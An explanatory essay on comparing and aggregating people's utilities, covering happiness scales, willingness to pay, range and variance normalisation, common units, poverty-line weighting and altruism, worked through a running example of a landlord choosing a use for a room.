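Using happiness scores to compare two people's utility works only if a point means the same everywhere on the scale and for both people. Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019) that the choice of scores can change which group has the higher average. Suppose a survey offers the answers "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". Everyone in one town is pretty happy, while in another town 40% are not too happy and 60% are very happy. If we score the answers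 1, 2 and 3, the second town has the higher average, 2.2 to 2. If we score them 0, 2 and 3, the first town does, 2 to 1.8. Both sets of scores keep the answers in the right order, and we can't tell from the answers alone which set is right.

Bond and Lang examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and could reverse the standard results in all of them by transforming the scale in ways they considered plausible. In their tests, they also consistently rejected the hypothesis that different groups translate their feelings into answers in the same way.

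In 2022, Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald offered some evidence that people's utilities can be compared. They used surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in three countries over four decades, with about 700,000 observations. A single number for how someone felt predicted later behaviour better than a combined set of economic and social variables. The lower people rated their feelings, the more likely they were to leave a neighbourhood, a partner or a job, or to go to hospital. The relationship was nearly a straight line, so a one-point difference in rating went with a similar change in the likelihood of these actions at most points on the scale.

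That makes it harder to dismiss the numbers as arbitrary, and it is evidence against the more extreme ways of stretching the scale. But the straight line describes averages over many people. It could appear even if Lena used only the middle of the scale and Mara used all of it, as long as the averages mixed people with different habits. Leaving a job also depends on whether a person can afford to.

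In a 2023 working paper, Daniel Benjamin and co-authors tried to measure differences in how people use response scales. They asked about 3,350 online workers questions about well-being, along with calibration questions that have the same objective answer for everyone. They found substantial differences in scale use, which correlated with demographic characteristics. Adjusting for the differences in scale use changed the results in some standard applications but not in others.

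Suppose Mara and Lena rate how dark the same grey circles are. If Mara's ratings run from 1 to 10 and Lena's only from 4 to 7, Lena covers in three points what Mara covers in nine, so we might count a one-point rise in Lena's satisfaction as three of Mara's points. With the survey answers above, this would raise Lena's weight from 2 to 6 and the nursery would win. The correction assumes that Lena uses the scale for her feelings in the same way as for shades of grey. Robbins could add that it corrects only how people report their feelings, and that two people who report in the same way might still feel differently.

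Even a perfect measure of satisfaction might not be what the landlord wants. Pivato notes that people adapt to their circumstances, compare themselves with those around them and judge their lives by their own aspirations. A slave who has learned to expect nothing may report more satisfaction than a spoiled millionaire. If Lena wants the nursery for a neighbour's children, getting it may not make her more satisfied with her own life.

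### Willingness to pay

Money seems like an easier common unit. The landlord can ask each tenant the most they would pay to get their favourite room instead of their least favourite, and treat the amounts as measures of how much they care. Similarly, in the voting mechanisms that Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves proposed in the early 1970s, people in effect vote for public policies by bidding money. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) sets out conditions under which a planner may measure everyone's utility differences in units of one commodity, though it doesn't claim that these units capture what people feel.

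As in Kaldor's test, the amounts people bid depend partly on how much money they have. Suppose Mara earns €5,000 a month and Lena €1,000, and each would give up at most a tenth of a month's income. Mara bids €500 and Lena €100. Measured in euros, Mara's gain is five times Lena's, although both would give up the same share of their income. Pivato (2009) writes in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that a wealthy minority can literally buy the policy it prefers. Equal incomes wouldn't entirely remove the problem, because someone with high medical bills will bid less than a healthy neighbour who wants the room no more than she does.

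Some cost-benefit analyses use weights that can correct for this. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income in the same way for both women, losing a tenth of her income lowers each woman's well-being by the same amount. An extra euro then raises Lena's well-being five times as much as Mara's, and, weighted this way, the two bids count equally. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, reports growing interest in weighted benefit-cost analysis, whose weights are meant to reflect both differences in how much income affects people's well-being and judgements of social priority.

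Such weights may well be better than none, but the correction assumes that income affects Mara's and Lena's well-being in the same way. This is the inference from one person to another that Robbins criticised, so the bids can't provide evidence for it.

### When rough comparisons are enough

None of these methods can give the landlord an exact weight, but she may not need one. Amartya Sen argued in 1970 that some comparisons are obvious even if precise ones are impossible, and asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. Suppose Nero went from his worst outcome to his best, while a million Romans each fell a tenth of the way from best to worst. The fire would then increase the total only if Nero's weight were more than 100,000 times that of an average Roman, which we can reject without knowing anyone's exact weight.

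Sen proposed using a set of possible weights for people's utilities. One option ranks above another if its weighted total is larger for every choice of weights in the set. If the set contains all positive weights, this is the Pareto criterion, and if it fixes the ratios between the weights exactly, it gives a complete ranking. Most evidence would narrow the set without fixing the ratios exactly, which would give a ranking between these two extremes.

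Suppose the landlord is confident that Mara and Tom should have equal weights, and that Lena's weight is between 1.2 and 2.3 times theirs. Each option's total changes at a constant rate as Lena's weight rises, so the landlord only needs to compare the options at the two ends of the range.

| Use of the room | Total if w = 1.2 | Total if w = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Garden room | 2.04 | 2.535 |
| Workshop | 2 | 2 |
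| Library | 1.66 | 2.265 |
| Nursery | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Store | 1.28 | 1.72 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The garden room has the highest total at both ends of the range of weights, so it also has the highest total at every weight in between. The method ranks 12 of the 15 pairs, compared with 7 for the Pareto criterion. It can't rank the workshop, library and nursery against one another, but the landlord doesn't need those rankings to choose a room.

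With so wide a range for Lena, however, the garden room is sure to win only if Tom's weight is between about 0.91 and 1.1 times Mara's. If the landlord could narrow Lena's range to between 1.5 and 2, the garden room would be sure to win with Tom's weight anywhere between 0.5 and 1.4. If the landlord had to widen Lena's range to between 1.2 and 3, the nursery would beat the garden room at the upper end, and she would need better evidence or some other reason to choose between them.

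Pivato defines approximate comparisons without assuming numerical utilities. He describes a person by a physical state, which includes health and wealth, and a psychological state, which includes beliefs and desires. An approximate comparison is a transitive but possibly incomplete ranking of combinations of the two. When two combinations share a psychological state, the ranking must agree with the preferences of a person with that psychology. Also, for any person in any state, there must be some state, perhaps an extreme one, that would make a given other person at least as well off, and another that would make her no better off.

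A checklist could fill in such a ranking by counting one person as better off than another whenever she scores higher on every item. Pivato finds this plausible when the gap is large, as between a healthy, safe family and one suffering in a concentration camp, but he also shows that an obvious way of building comparisons from several criteria fails. To see how a checklist can go wrong, suppose that money and health are each scored from 0 to 10, and that Mara cares mostly about health and Lena mostly about money.

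| State | Money | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Mara, healthy | 2 | 7 |
| Mara, rich | 8 | 3 |
| Lena, rich | 7 | 2 |
| Lena, healthy | 3 | 8 |

Mara prefers being healthy to being rich, and when she and Lena are both rich, Mara scores higher on both items. Lena prefers being rich to being healthy, but when they are both healthy, Lena scores higher on both items. The ranking is therefore circular. We can avoid this only by overruling one woman's preference about her own life or by declining to compare the two when the gap is this small. Pivato's first condition rules out overruling either preference.

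Pivato gives two possible explanations for the gaps in an approximate ranking. There may be a complete and correct ranking of which we know only a part, or it may make sense to call one person better off than another only when the difference is unambiguous. Someone who accepts the first explanation would expect better surveys to narrow Lena's range, but someone who accepts the second would not. At present, both would choose the garden room.

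## Setting the scales by formula

If the landlord has no evidence about how Lena's scale compares with Mara's, or doesn't trust the evidence she has, she can put everyone's utilities through the same formula and add up the results. This formula, called a normalisation, uses only each person's own preferences. But there are many such formulas, and they don't all lead to the same room.

### Range normalisation

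The best-known formula is the 0-to-1 scale of relative utilitarianism:

Nᵢ(x) = (Uᵢ(x) − worstᵢ) / (bestᵢ − worstᵢ)

The room table already uses this scale, so the workshop wins with 2.00, just ahead of the garden room with 1.95. The rule's name comes from Dhillon and Mertens's *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), but the formula is older. Fleurbaey and Zuber's *Fair Utilitarianism* (2021) reports that Arrow credited it to Abraham Kaplan in 1951.

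In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) justify the rule by adding one condition to Harsanyi's premises. If two people want opposite things equally strongly and everyone else is indifferent, the group must be indifferent too. Karni and Weymark measure the strength of a preference in probability. Mara prefers p to q with strength 0.3 if moving from q to p matters as much to her as an extra 30% chance of her best option instead of her worst.

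Comparing two lotteries shows how this fixes the weights. The first gives a 20/27 chance of the garden room and otherwise nothing. The second gives an 11/36 chance of the workshop and otherwise the nursery.

| | First lottery | Second lottery | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 0.667 | 0.306 | 0.361 |
| Tom | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0 |
| Lena | 0.333 | 0.694 | −0.361 |

Tom is indifferent, and Mara and Lena disagree with equal strength, so the group must be indifferent. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of utilities, so 0.361 times Mara's weight must equal 0.361 times Lena's. Karni and Weymark prove that such a pair of lotteries exists for any two people if Independent Prospects holds, so all the weights are equal.

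The argument assumes that a step of 0.361 towards one's best option matters equally no matter who takes it. Karni and Weymark call this a normative judgement. They treat people as equally capable of well-being, as Robbins was willing to do, even if people in fact differ. A landlord who thinks Lena has much more at stake than Mara could reject the condition without making a logical mistake.

*Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad* (Segal 2000) reaches similar weights by asking how a society should divide a stock of goods. Suppose the landlord has €100 to hand out and getting nothing is worth 0 to each tenant. On the scales she happens to have, the full €100 is worth 10 to Mara and 4 to Tom. If the two dictatorships, giving Mara everything and giving Tom everything, are equally bad, 10 times Mara's weight must equal 4 times Tom's. Each person's weight is then inversely proportional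 to the most utility that person could get. But someone who thinks that €100 would do far more for Tom than for Mara won't agree that the two dictatorships are equally bad.

Dhillon and Mertens start from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. They mainly change independence, dropping the requirement that the group ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another. The resulting rule still makes little use of third options. Taking the library or the store off the list changes nobody's scale, because neither is anyone's best or worst option. *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon 1995) offers another derivation, but Karni and Weymark report a counterexample to one of the results the published version relies on and leave open whether the derivation is correct.

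### When the list of options changes

Now suppose building rules forbid a nursery. The nursery's total was only 1.20, so it wasn't going to win. But Lena's best remaining option is now the library, so her 0.55 for it becomes 1, and her 0.45 for the garden room becomes 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. The garden room's total rises to 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.82 = 2.32, while the workshop's stays at 2.00. The group switches from the workshop to the garden room, although nobody feels differently about either.

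Lena does better once her favourite is impossible, so she would have been wise never to suggest it. Mara and Tom, by contrast, gain by keeping options on the list that Lena would love but won't get.

Karni and Weymark concede that this dependence on the menu is arguably unsatisfactory and compare it with the Borda count. The garden room is worth less than half of what Lena wants most, whether or not the rules allow a nursery. One could defend the rule by saying that the nursery gives us this information, but the landlord discards it by stretching her scale when a nursery is forbidden.

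Rescaling for each new menu can also make the group's choices cycle. With only two options, range normalisation gives 1 to the option a person prefers and 0 to the other, so adding up the numbers is the same as majority voting. The earlier majority cycle among Mara, Tom and Lena over three rooms therefore also arises when range normalisation is applied to each pair of rooms. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) proves that every method that sets the scales menu by menu from the spread of people's numbers can produce such cycles.

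They prefer to set each scale once, over a wide range of possible choices, and keep it for every decision. A fixed scale also allows a decision to matter more to one person than to another. If the landlord rescales for each decision, Lena gets as much say over the colour of the dustbins as over the nursery, even if she hardly cares about the dustbins and Mara does care about them.

### Variance normalisation

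MacAskill and colleagues write mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and has to compare what the theories put at stake. They think that their arguments apply to comparisons between people as well. Their preferred formula is

Zᵢ(x) = (Uᵢ(x) − mᵢ) / sᵢ

Here mᵢ is the mean of person i's utilities and sᵢ is their standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Everyone's normalised utilities then have the same variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean changes every option's total by the same amount, so only dividing by sᵢ affects which option is chosen.

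If the six uses of the room are equally likely, the standard deviations are about 0.390 for Mara, 0.315 for Tom and 0.343 for Lena. Dividing by them gives these totals:

| Use of the room | Mara | Tom | Lena | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 2.563 | 3.176 | 0 | 5.739 |
| Garden room | 2.307 | 1.905 | 1.313 | 5.525 |
| Nursery | 0 | 0.635 | 2.917 | 3.552 |

The workshop wins again. Tom's numbers vary least, so one unit on his original scale counts most.

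The result depends on assuming that the six options are equally likely, and no fact about the room makes them so. If we give the workshop a probability of 50% and each of the others 10%, the garden room wins by about 5.27 to 5.25. The landlord would get the same result by listing five kinds of workshop and giving every entry on the list equal probability. She might defend equal probabilities by saying that she has no reason to expect one use more than another, but she would still have to decide whether a workshop with a red door is a separate use.

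MacAskill and colleagues suggest using the probabilities that a decision-maker would assign, before seeing any evidence, to each option being available. If she used her current probabilities instead, everyone's scale would shift whenever she learned something. A group needs one shared set of these probabilities, but its members may disagree about them. MacAskill and colleagues reply that such disagreement causes trouble for other methods of aggregation too. This is fair, but the landlord still needs a way to choose the shared set.

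Their case for using the variance starts from the principle that everyone should have an equal say. Someone who is indifferent between all six options has no influence on the sum, and the further a person's numbers are from that flat pattern, the more influence they have. If we treat the six numbers as coordinates and use ordinary geometrical distance, a person's distance from the nearest flat pattern is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distance means equal variance. If we count only the largest departure from the flat pattern, equal distance gives range normalisation instead. MacAskill and colleagues grant that the geometrical argument isn't decisive by itself.

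In a second argument, they suppose that we know nothing about what other people want and give one person a little extra weight. Under variance normalisation, the expected benefit of that extra weight to the person who gets it, measured on their own normalised scale, is the same whoever they are. If we consider only how likely the extra weight is to change the decision, and not how much the change matters, we get a third formula, which makes the average gap between two options the same for everyone.

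Range and variance normalisation differ most when people distribute their scores differently across the options. Suppose the room has a hundred possible uses. Mara gives 1 to half of them and 0 to the rest. Lena gives 1 to one use, 0 to another and very nearly 0.5 to all the others. Under range normalisation, Mara gets her way in almost every choice between two uses that she ranks differently, because Lena's preferences between most uses are so slight. Lena's standard deviation is about 0.07 and Mara's is 0.5, so variance normalisation multiplies Lena's influence relative to Mara's by about seven. This gives Lena more say over ordinary choices, but she now outweighs several people like Mara when her favourite is one of the options.

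Amartya Sen pointed out in 1970 that range normalisation has alternatives that look just as fair. For example, we could set everyone's worst option at 0 and make their utilities for all the options add up to 1. In the room example, this divides Mara's numbers by 2.8, Tom's by 2.7 and Lena's by 2.4, and the garden room wins by 0.731 to 0.728. Sen used this to argue against calling any such scale fair. MacAskill and colleagues answer that his alternative treats mirror-image preferences unequally. It gives someone who loves one of six options and is indifferent between the rest five times the weight of someone who hates one and is indifferent between the rest. This objection rules out Sen's formula but not range or variance normalisation, which both treat mirror-image preferences equally.

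### What people gain by misreporting

So far the tenants have reported their preferences honestly. Suppose Lena reports 0.6 for the garden room when its true value to her is 0.45. Under range normalisation, the garden room's score rises to 2.10 and it beats the workshop, so Lena gets a result worth 0.45 to her instead of 0. Tom can misreport too. If he reports 0 for the garden room, its score can't exceed 1.9, whatever Lena reports. If everyone does this, the reports soon become a poor guide to how strong anyone's preferences are. The same problem affects AI models trained on several people's ratings.

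Lena's misreport also works under variance normalisation. Her false 0.6 raises her standard deviation from 0.343 to 0.351, so each unit on her scale counts slightly less. But her contribution to the garden room still rises from 1.31 to 1.71, and the garden room wins by 5.92 to 5.74.

The formula does prevent Lena from gaining influence by multiplying all her numbers by ten. It also limits the gap she can put between any two options to √12, or about 3.46, when there are six equally likely options. Mara and Tom together put the workshop 5.10 ahead of the nursery, so if they both answer honestly, Lena can't win the nursery whatever she reports. Range normalisation gives a similar guarantee, since Lena can contribute a gap of at most 1 and the other two put the workshop 1.8 ahead. Without normalisation, tripling her numbers was enough to win her the nursery.

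### Utility monsters

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described a "utility monster", a being that gets so much more utility from resources than anyone else that maximising the sum would mean sacrificing everybody else to it. Multiplying Lena's column by 100 turns her into one. The nursery's total becomes 100.2, while the workshop's stays at 2. Her preferences haven't changed, so she is a utility monster only because of the scale we chose for her numbers, and any normalisation removes the effect.

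Things are different if we have good evidence that Lena really feels a hundred times as much. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish three purposes for a normalisation. We might use it to describe how people's utilities actually compare. We might use it to set aside real differences, because it seems unfair for one person's strong feelings to decide everything. Or we might use it to help people reach an equitable agreement when there is no fact about how their utilities compare.

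Range normalisation is hard to believe as a description. Suppose the workshop's dust would give Lena severe asthma, while Mara would find the nursery a bit dull. The formula counts both as a fall from 1 to 0. If the landlord adopts it for fairness, she is choosing to ignore a difference she can see, and she owes Lena an explanation. The formula suits the third purpose best, but that purpose applies only if comparisons are indeterminate, which seems doubtful when comparing severe asthma with mild boredom.

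A wide reference set creates the opposite of a utility monster, a person whose preferences barely count. Suppose Lena longs for the war in her home country to end, which nobody in the house can affect. Peace matters 99 times as much to her as the whole step from an empty room to a nursery. Because she cares so much more about peace, the nursery is worth only 0.01 on a scale that runs from war with an empty room to peace with a nursery, and her preferences about the room almost vanish from the sum. Mara cares about little besides the room, so she keeps nearly all her influence.

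Variance normalisation reduces this effect if the wish is unlikely to come true. If peace has a probability of 1 in 10,000, independent of what happens to the room, Lena's standard deviation rises from 0.343 to about 1.05, so her weight falls to about a third of what it was, rather than a hundredth. If peace has a probability of one half, her weight falls to less than a hundredth. The landlord can keep the war out of the calculation by setting the scales from the six uses of the room alone, but then the result again depends on whether a nursery is on the list.

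### One unit for everyone

Peter Caradonna and Zachary Raines don't use the spread of people's numbers. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, they call utilities comparable if one common unit can measure all of them. The unit is a change in the world that we can define without mentioning anyone's preferences. Write φₜ(x) for the situation x with t units of some good added. The good is a common unit if

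Uᵢ(φₜ(x)) = Uᵢ(x) + t

for every person i, every situation x and every feasible amount t.

The simplest case is quasilinear utility, which is the amount of one good plus a number that depends on the other goods. Suppose the household has k euros in a shared kitty and h hours of heating a day. Mara's utility is k + 4√h and Lena's is k + 6√h. Another euro in the kitty adds 1 to each utility, however much money or heating they already have. Going from 4 to 9 hours of heating adds 4 to Mara's utility and 6 to Lena's, so it is worth 4 extra euros in the kitty to Mara and 6 to Lena. The landlord can compare the two gains because both are in euros. The unit can also be something other than a physical good, such as "1% more of everything".

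Caradonna and Raines also give a test for whether a common unit exists. A utility function's gradient lists how fast utility rises with each good. Apart from a mild regularity condition, utilities are comparable exactly when no combination of people's gradients, with coefficients that add up to 1, equals zero. This means that from every starting point, some small change must raise everyone's utility at the same rate. Utilities of U and 2U fail the test because whatever adds 1 to the first adds 2 to the second. Mara's and Otto's utilities fail on any scale because every change she likes makes him worse off.

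Mara, Tom and Lena pass the test in more than one way. When the options are lotteries, a small change is a shift in probabilities, and several shifts could serve as the unit.

| Unit | What the group adds up | Best use of the room |
|---|---|---|
| Moving probability from the empty room to the store | The three utilities with equal weights | Workshop (2 to 1.95) |
| Moving probability from the empty room to the garden room | The utilities with weights of 1, 1.5 and 2 | Garden room (2.7 to 2.5) |
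| Multiplying the chance of every use except the empty room by the same factor | The logarithms of the utilities | Garden room |

Everyone's utility for the store is 0.4, so moving one percentage point of probability from the empty room to the store adds 0.004 to each person's utility, and the weights are equal. Moving the same point to the garden room instead adds 0.009 for Mara, 0.006 for Tom and 0.0045 for Lena. For these gains to count equally, Tom needs 1.5 times Mara's weight and Lena needs twice Mara's. Doubling every probability except the empty room's doubles all three utilities and raises every logarithm by the same amount. Adding the logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the utilities, which is Nash's rule from bargaining theory.

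Caradonna and Raines prove this more generally for lotteries over sums of money, where everyone agrees on the best and worst prize. Using a shift of probability from the worst prize to the best as the unit gives relative utilitarianism. Using other shifts that everyone likes gives Harsanyi's weighted sum with other weights, and using proportional changes gives the Nash product. If the group is varied enough, these units and mixtures of them are the only ones possible. The result explains how the three rules are related, but it doesn't settle which unit the landlord should use. She gets a workshop if her yardstick is the store and a garden room if it is the garden room.

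The theory is more useful for detecting sums that have no common unit. Caradonna and Raines give an example in which three households, with incomes of 1, 1 and 2, buy two goods priced at 1 each. The first household spends 20% of its income on good 1, the second 50% and the third 80%. A government can raise one unit of revenue by taxing either good.

Economists often measure how well off a household is by a money metric, the income that would make it equally well off at some fixed reference prices. With reference prices of 2 and 1, the households' summed loss is about 1.55 if the government taxes good 1 and 1.31 if it taxes good 2, so the government should tax good 2. But if losses are measured in proportional increases in everything a household consumes, the sums are about 0.65 and 0.88, and the government should tax good 1. The tax on good 1 falls mainly on the richest household, whose loss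 is large in money but smaller as a share of its income.

The money metrics fail the gradient test, although they all use the same reference prices. At a bundle with one unit of each good, the three households' measures rise by 2/3, 4/3 and 2 per unit of good 1, and by 4/3, 4/3 and 1 per unit of good 2. At these rates, the only change that raises the first two measures by exactly 1 is an extra 0.75 units of good 2 with no change in good 1, and it raises the third measure by only 0.75. So the summed money figures don't have a common unit, even though each is in euros. The proportional measure has a common unit, but a government that uses it has decided to treat a 1% loss as equally important for rich and poor.

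A common unit doesn't show that people feel the same amount of satisfaction. If Lena felt every pleasure and disappointment ten times as intensely as Mara but made the same choices as before, the store would still be worth 0.4 on her scale, and moving probability to it would still be a valid common unit. The definition also requires two people with identical preferences to have utilities that differ only by a constant. This rules out the tenfold difference that Robbins's visitor claimed, but without evidence about what anyone feels.

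### Equal value at a poverty line

Fleurbaey and Zuber choose their formula by looking at what it implies for sharing income. They divide each person's utility by its slope at a poverty line z:

W = Σᵢ uᵢ(xᵢ) / uᵢ′(z)

Here xᵢ is a person's income, and uᵢ′(z) is the rate at which that person's utility rises with income at the line. An extra euro therefore counts equally for everyone exactly at the line. For example, suppose the line is €1,000 a month, Mara's lottery utility is the square root of her income, and Lena's is the logarithm of hers. Lena is then more cautious about risk than Mara. The table shows how much an extra euro counts.

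| Monthly income | Mara | Lena |
|---|---|---|
| €500 | 1.41 | 2 |
| €1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| €2,000 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

A euro given to anyone below the line counts for more than 1, and a euro given to anyone above it counts for less than 1. So a transfer from someone above the line to someone below it is always an improvement, as long as neither person crosses the line. Fleurbaey and Zuber prove that if nobody enjoys risk and the group meets Harsanyi's premises, this is the only way of scaling utilities that guarantees such transfers are improvements.

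Range normalisation can lead to the opposite recommendation. It needs a highest and a lowest income, and since income has no natural limits, suppose they are €10,000 and €100. If Mara has €950 and Lena has €1,100, moving a euro from Mara to Lena then raises total scaled utility. This happens even though Mara is below the line and Lena is above it, because Lena's scaled utility rises more steeply at these incomes.

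The poverty-line formula doesn't always favour the poorer person either. If Mara has €500 and Lena has €600, a euro counts 1.41 for Mara and 1.67 for Lena, so the rule favours moving money from Mara to Lena. Fleurbaey and Zuber show that, unless everyone has the same attitude to risk, no rule that meets Harsanyi's premises approves every transfer from a richer to a poorer person. They think it reasonable to give cautious people priority below the line, because they regard risk aversion as a burden that makes bad luck worse. This will not persuade someone who thinks Mara has the stronger claim because she has less money.

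They also derive the formula in a second way, which compares populations and doesn't assume that everyone dislikes risk. Suppose that when everyone has income z, adding one more person at z makes the world neither better nor worse. Then everyone's utility must be equal at that income. Suppose also that a group facing a given risk is never better off for having a more cautious member in place of a less cautious one, and that Lena is more cautious than Mara. If their utility curves crossed at z, Lena's would be higher on one side, and under some small risks the group would be better off with her than with Mara. The curves must therefore touch at z without crossing, so their slopes there are equal.

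The formula limits inequality around the line. If Mara and Lena have €1,000 to share, the best division gives Lena €618 and Mara €382, so both are below the line. If they have €4,000, Mara gets €2,438 and Lena €1,562, so both are above it. By contrast, Fleurbaey and Zuber show that under range normalisation, some combinations of preferences give one person almost everything, however much there is to share.

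The landlord can't use this formula to choose a room, because a workshop isn't an amount of something all three tenants want more of. Even for income, someone has to decide where to set the line. If the line is €500 instead of €1,000, the best way for Mara and Lena to share €1,000 is to take half each.

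## Preferences about other people

The rules so far take each tenant's numbers as given, whether or not they include concern for others. Now suppose the room table records only personal utility, the part of a person's utility that concerns their own situation. Total utility also includes what they care about in other people's situations. If Mara is fond of Lena, who would love the nursery, Mara's personal utility for it is still 0, but her total utility is higher. The landlord has to decide which kind to add up. She may also have trouble working out the total utilities, because Lena may be fond of Mara too.

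### When two people care about each other

Let x₁ and x₂ be two people's personal utilities and U₁ and U₂ their total utilities. If each cares about the other's total utility, then

U₁ = x₁ + aU₂

U₂ = x₂ + bU₁

where a and b measure how much they care. This looks circular, but substituting the second equation into the first gives U₁ = x₁ + ax₂ + abU₁, and therefore

U₁ = (x₁ + ax₂) / (1 − ab)

Suppose Mara and Lena get the garden room and a and b are both 0.5. Mara's total utility is (0.9 + 0.225)/0.75 = 1.5, and Lena's is (0.45 + 0.45)/0.75 = 1.2. As a check, 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.5. Mara's pleasure pleases Lena, which pleases Mara again, but each time the effect returns to Mara it is only ab = 0.25 times as large as before, so the totals stay finite.

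The formula breaks down when ab = 1. Two lovers who care only about each other have U₁ = U₂ and U₂ = U₁, which any number satisfies, so we can't tell whether they are both blissful or both miserable. If each also has a personal utility of 1, the equations become U₁ = 1 + U₂ and U₂ = 1 + U₁, which have no solution. When ab is greater than 1, the solution is absurd. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) discusses a case from the economist David Pearce in which a and b are both 2. The formula then gives U₁ = −(x₁ + 2x₂)/3, so two people who love each other are both worse off whenever either of them enjoys anything. Pearce called this instability. If the first person lost 1, the second would lose 2, the first would lose another 4, and the losses would keep growing.

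For larger groups, Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studies well-behaved systems with dominant-diagonal matrices. In these linear examples, the condition holds if each person's weights on everyone else's utility add up to less than 1, ignoring minus signs, either as they stand or after a suitable change of units. For instance, a = 2 and b = 0.3 become 0.8 and 0.75 if we multiply the second person's utilities by 2.5. The product ab is 0.6 either way, and for two people who wish each other well, the condition is that ab is less than 1.

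We could avoid the circle by letting Mara care only about Lena's personal utility. David Bell and Ralph Keeney recommended this in 2009, partly to avoid double counting. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, prefer total utility because it more accurately captures what the other person wants. If two friends go out to dinner, each can care about everything that makes the evening good for the other, including both the food and the company.

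Fels and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Perfect and total altruism across the generations*, also favour total utility, on the grounds that a true altruist lets others judge their own welfare. Suppose each generation gives the next generation's total utility a weight of 0.4, the one after that 0.16, and so on. Since the next generation cares about its successors too, the resulting weights on personal utility are 1 for the present generation, then 0.4, 0.32, 0.256 and so on. The weight drops by 60% between the present generation and the next, but by only 20% at each later step. In 1928 Frank Ramsey considered generations that weigh themselves against their successors exactly as they weigh any two later generations against each other. Fels and Zeckhauser prove that in their model no generation can do this if it counts the others' total utilities.

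### Altruism without a utility scale

Saying that Mara adds half of Lena's utility to her own means nothing until we fix Lena's scale. On the table's scale, Mara likes the garden room best, with a total of 0.9 + 0.225 = 1.125. Multiplying Lena's column by five leaves Lena's preferences unchanged, but Mara then likes the nursery best, with a total of 2.5 compared with 2.025 for the garden room.

In *On pure altruism*, Dziewulski and Woźny (2026) avoid the problem by using only rankings. They describe an altruist, whom they call the parent, by a function that takes another person's ranking and returns the parent's own. The parent also has core preferences, which determine how the parent ranks any two options the other person finds equally good. One parent is more altruistic than another if the other person always prefers the first parent's choices, whatever that person's preferences are.

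One of their examples adds up ranks, as in the Borda count. For each person, an option gets one point for every option that the person ranks no higher than it, including the option itself.

| Use of the room | Mara's own ranking | Lena's ranking | Altruistic Mara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Garden room | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Library | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Nursery | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Store | 3 | 3 | 6 |
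| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Out of concern for Lena, Mara now puts the garden room and the library joint first.

Dziewulski and Woźny call a parent altruistic if she is at least as altruistic as someone who has the same core preferences and always follows them. They prove that this is equivalent to obeying the Pareto principle. When Mara's core preferences and Lena's agree, an altruistic Mara follows them, and she departs from either woman's wishes only when the two conflict. This standard is modest, since Mara would meet it even if she never gave way to Lena. Comparing degrees of altruism is more informative. Of two altruists with the same core preferences, the more altruistic one moves further from them. In the model, the parent's choices affect the other person but not the reverse, so it doesn't settle what happens when Lena also cares about Mara.

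### Counting Lena twice

Suppose Mara's total utility is her personal utility plus half of Lena's, both on the table's 0-to-1 scales, and everyone else cares only about themselves. The landlord then adds up everyone's total utility.

| Use of the room | Mara's total utility | Sum of personal utilities | Sum of total utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 1 | 2.00 | 2.000 |
| Garden room | 1.125 | 1.95 | 2.175 |
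| Library | 0.775 | 1.55 | 1.825 |
| Nursery | 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.700 |

The garden room now wins instead of the workshop, although each tenant would get as much out of each room as before. Lena's interests count fully in her own column and half in Mara's, for a total weight of 1.5, so she gets a better room only because she has a friend. The garden room still wins, by 2.05 to 1.89, if we rescale Mara's new numbers to run from 0 to 1.

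Using rankings doesn't remove the problem either. In a majority vote, the workshop beats the garden room if Mara votes in her own interest, but loses if she votes by the altruistic ranking above.

Now suppose Mara and Tom are both fond of Lena, and each adds 0.7 of her personal utility to their own. Lena's weight in the sum rises to 2.4, and the nursery wins by 2.60 to 2.58. Yet even counting Lena's feelings, both friends still prefer the garden room (Mara by 1.215 to 0.7 and Tom by 0.915 to 0.9). A sum can overrule a majority for good reasons, but here it does so because the friends' affection gives Lena extra weight, even though that affection doesn't lead either of them to prefer the nursery.

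Solving the equations for mutual concern shows what each person wants, but not how much each person's wishes should count. The landlord could undo the double counting by giving Lena's total utility a weight of 0.5 and everyone else's a weight of 1, so that the weighted sum equals the sum of personal utilities. Harsanyi's theorem allows these weights because they are all positive. But to choose them, the landlord must know how much Mara cares about Lena. If Mara added 1.2 times Lena's utility to her own, Lena's total would need a weight of −0.2, which the theorem doesn't allow.

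### The more generous sibling

In *Comparing Utilities* (2020), Abram Demski gives an example with five siblings, Primus, Secundus, Tertius, Quartus and Quintus. Each gives every other sibling's total utility a weight of 0.1, except Primus, who gives each of the others 0.2. If the group adds up its members' total utilities, how much does each sibling's personal utility count?

Call the weight on Primus's personal utility p and the weight on each of the others' s. A person's weight is 1 for their own column plus whatever comes through the people who care about them. Four siblings care about Primus at 0.1. Each of the others has Primus caring about them at 0.2 and three siblings at 0.1. So

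p = 1 + 0.4s

s = 1 + 0.2p + 0.3s

The solution is p = 55/31 (about 1.77) and s = 60/31 (about 1.94). Primus's interests count for one twelfth (about 8%) less than anyone else's, because each of the others benefits from his extra generosity and he doesn't.

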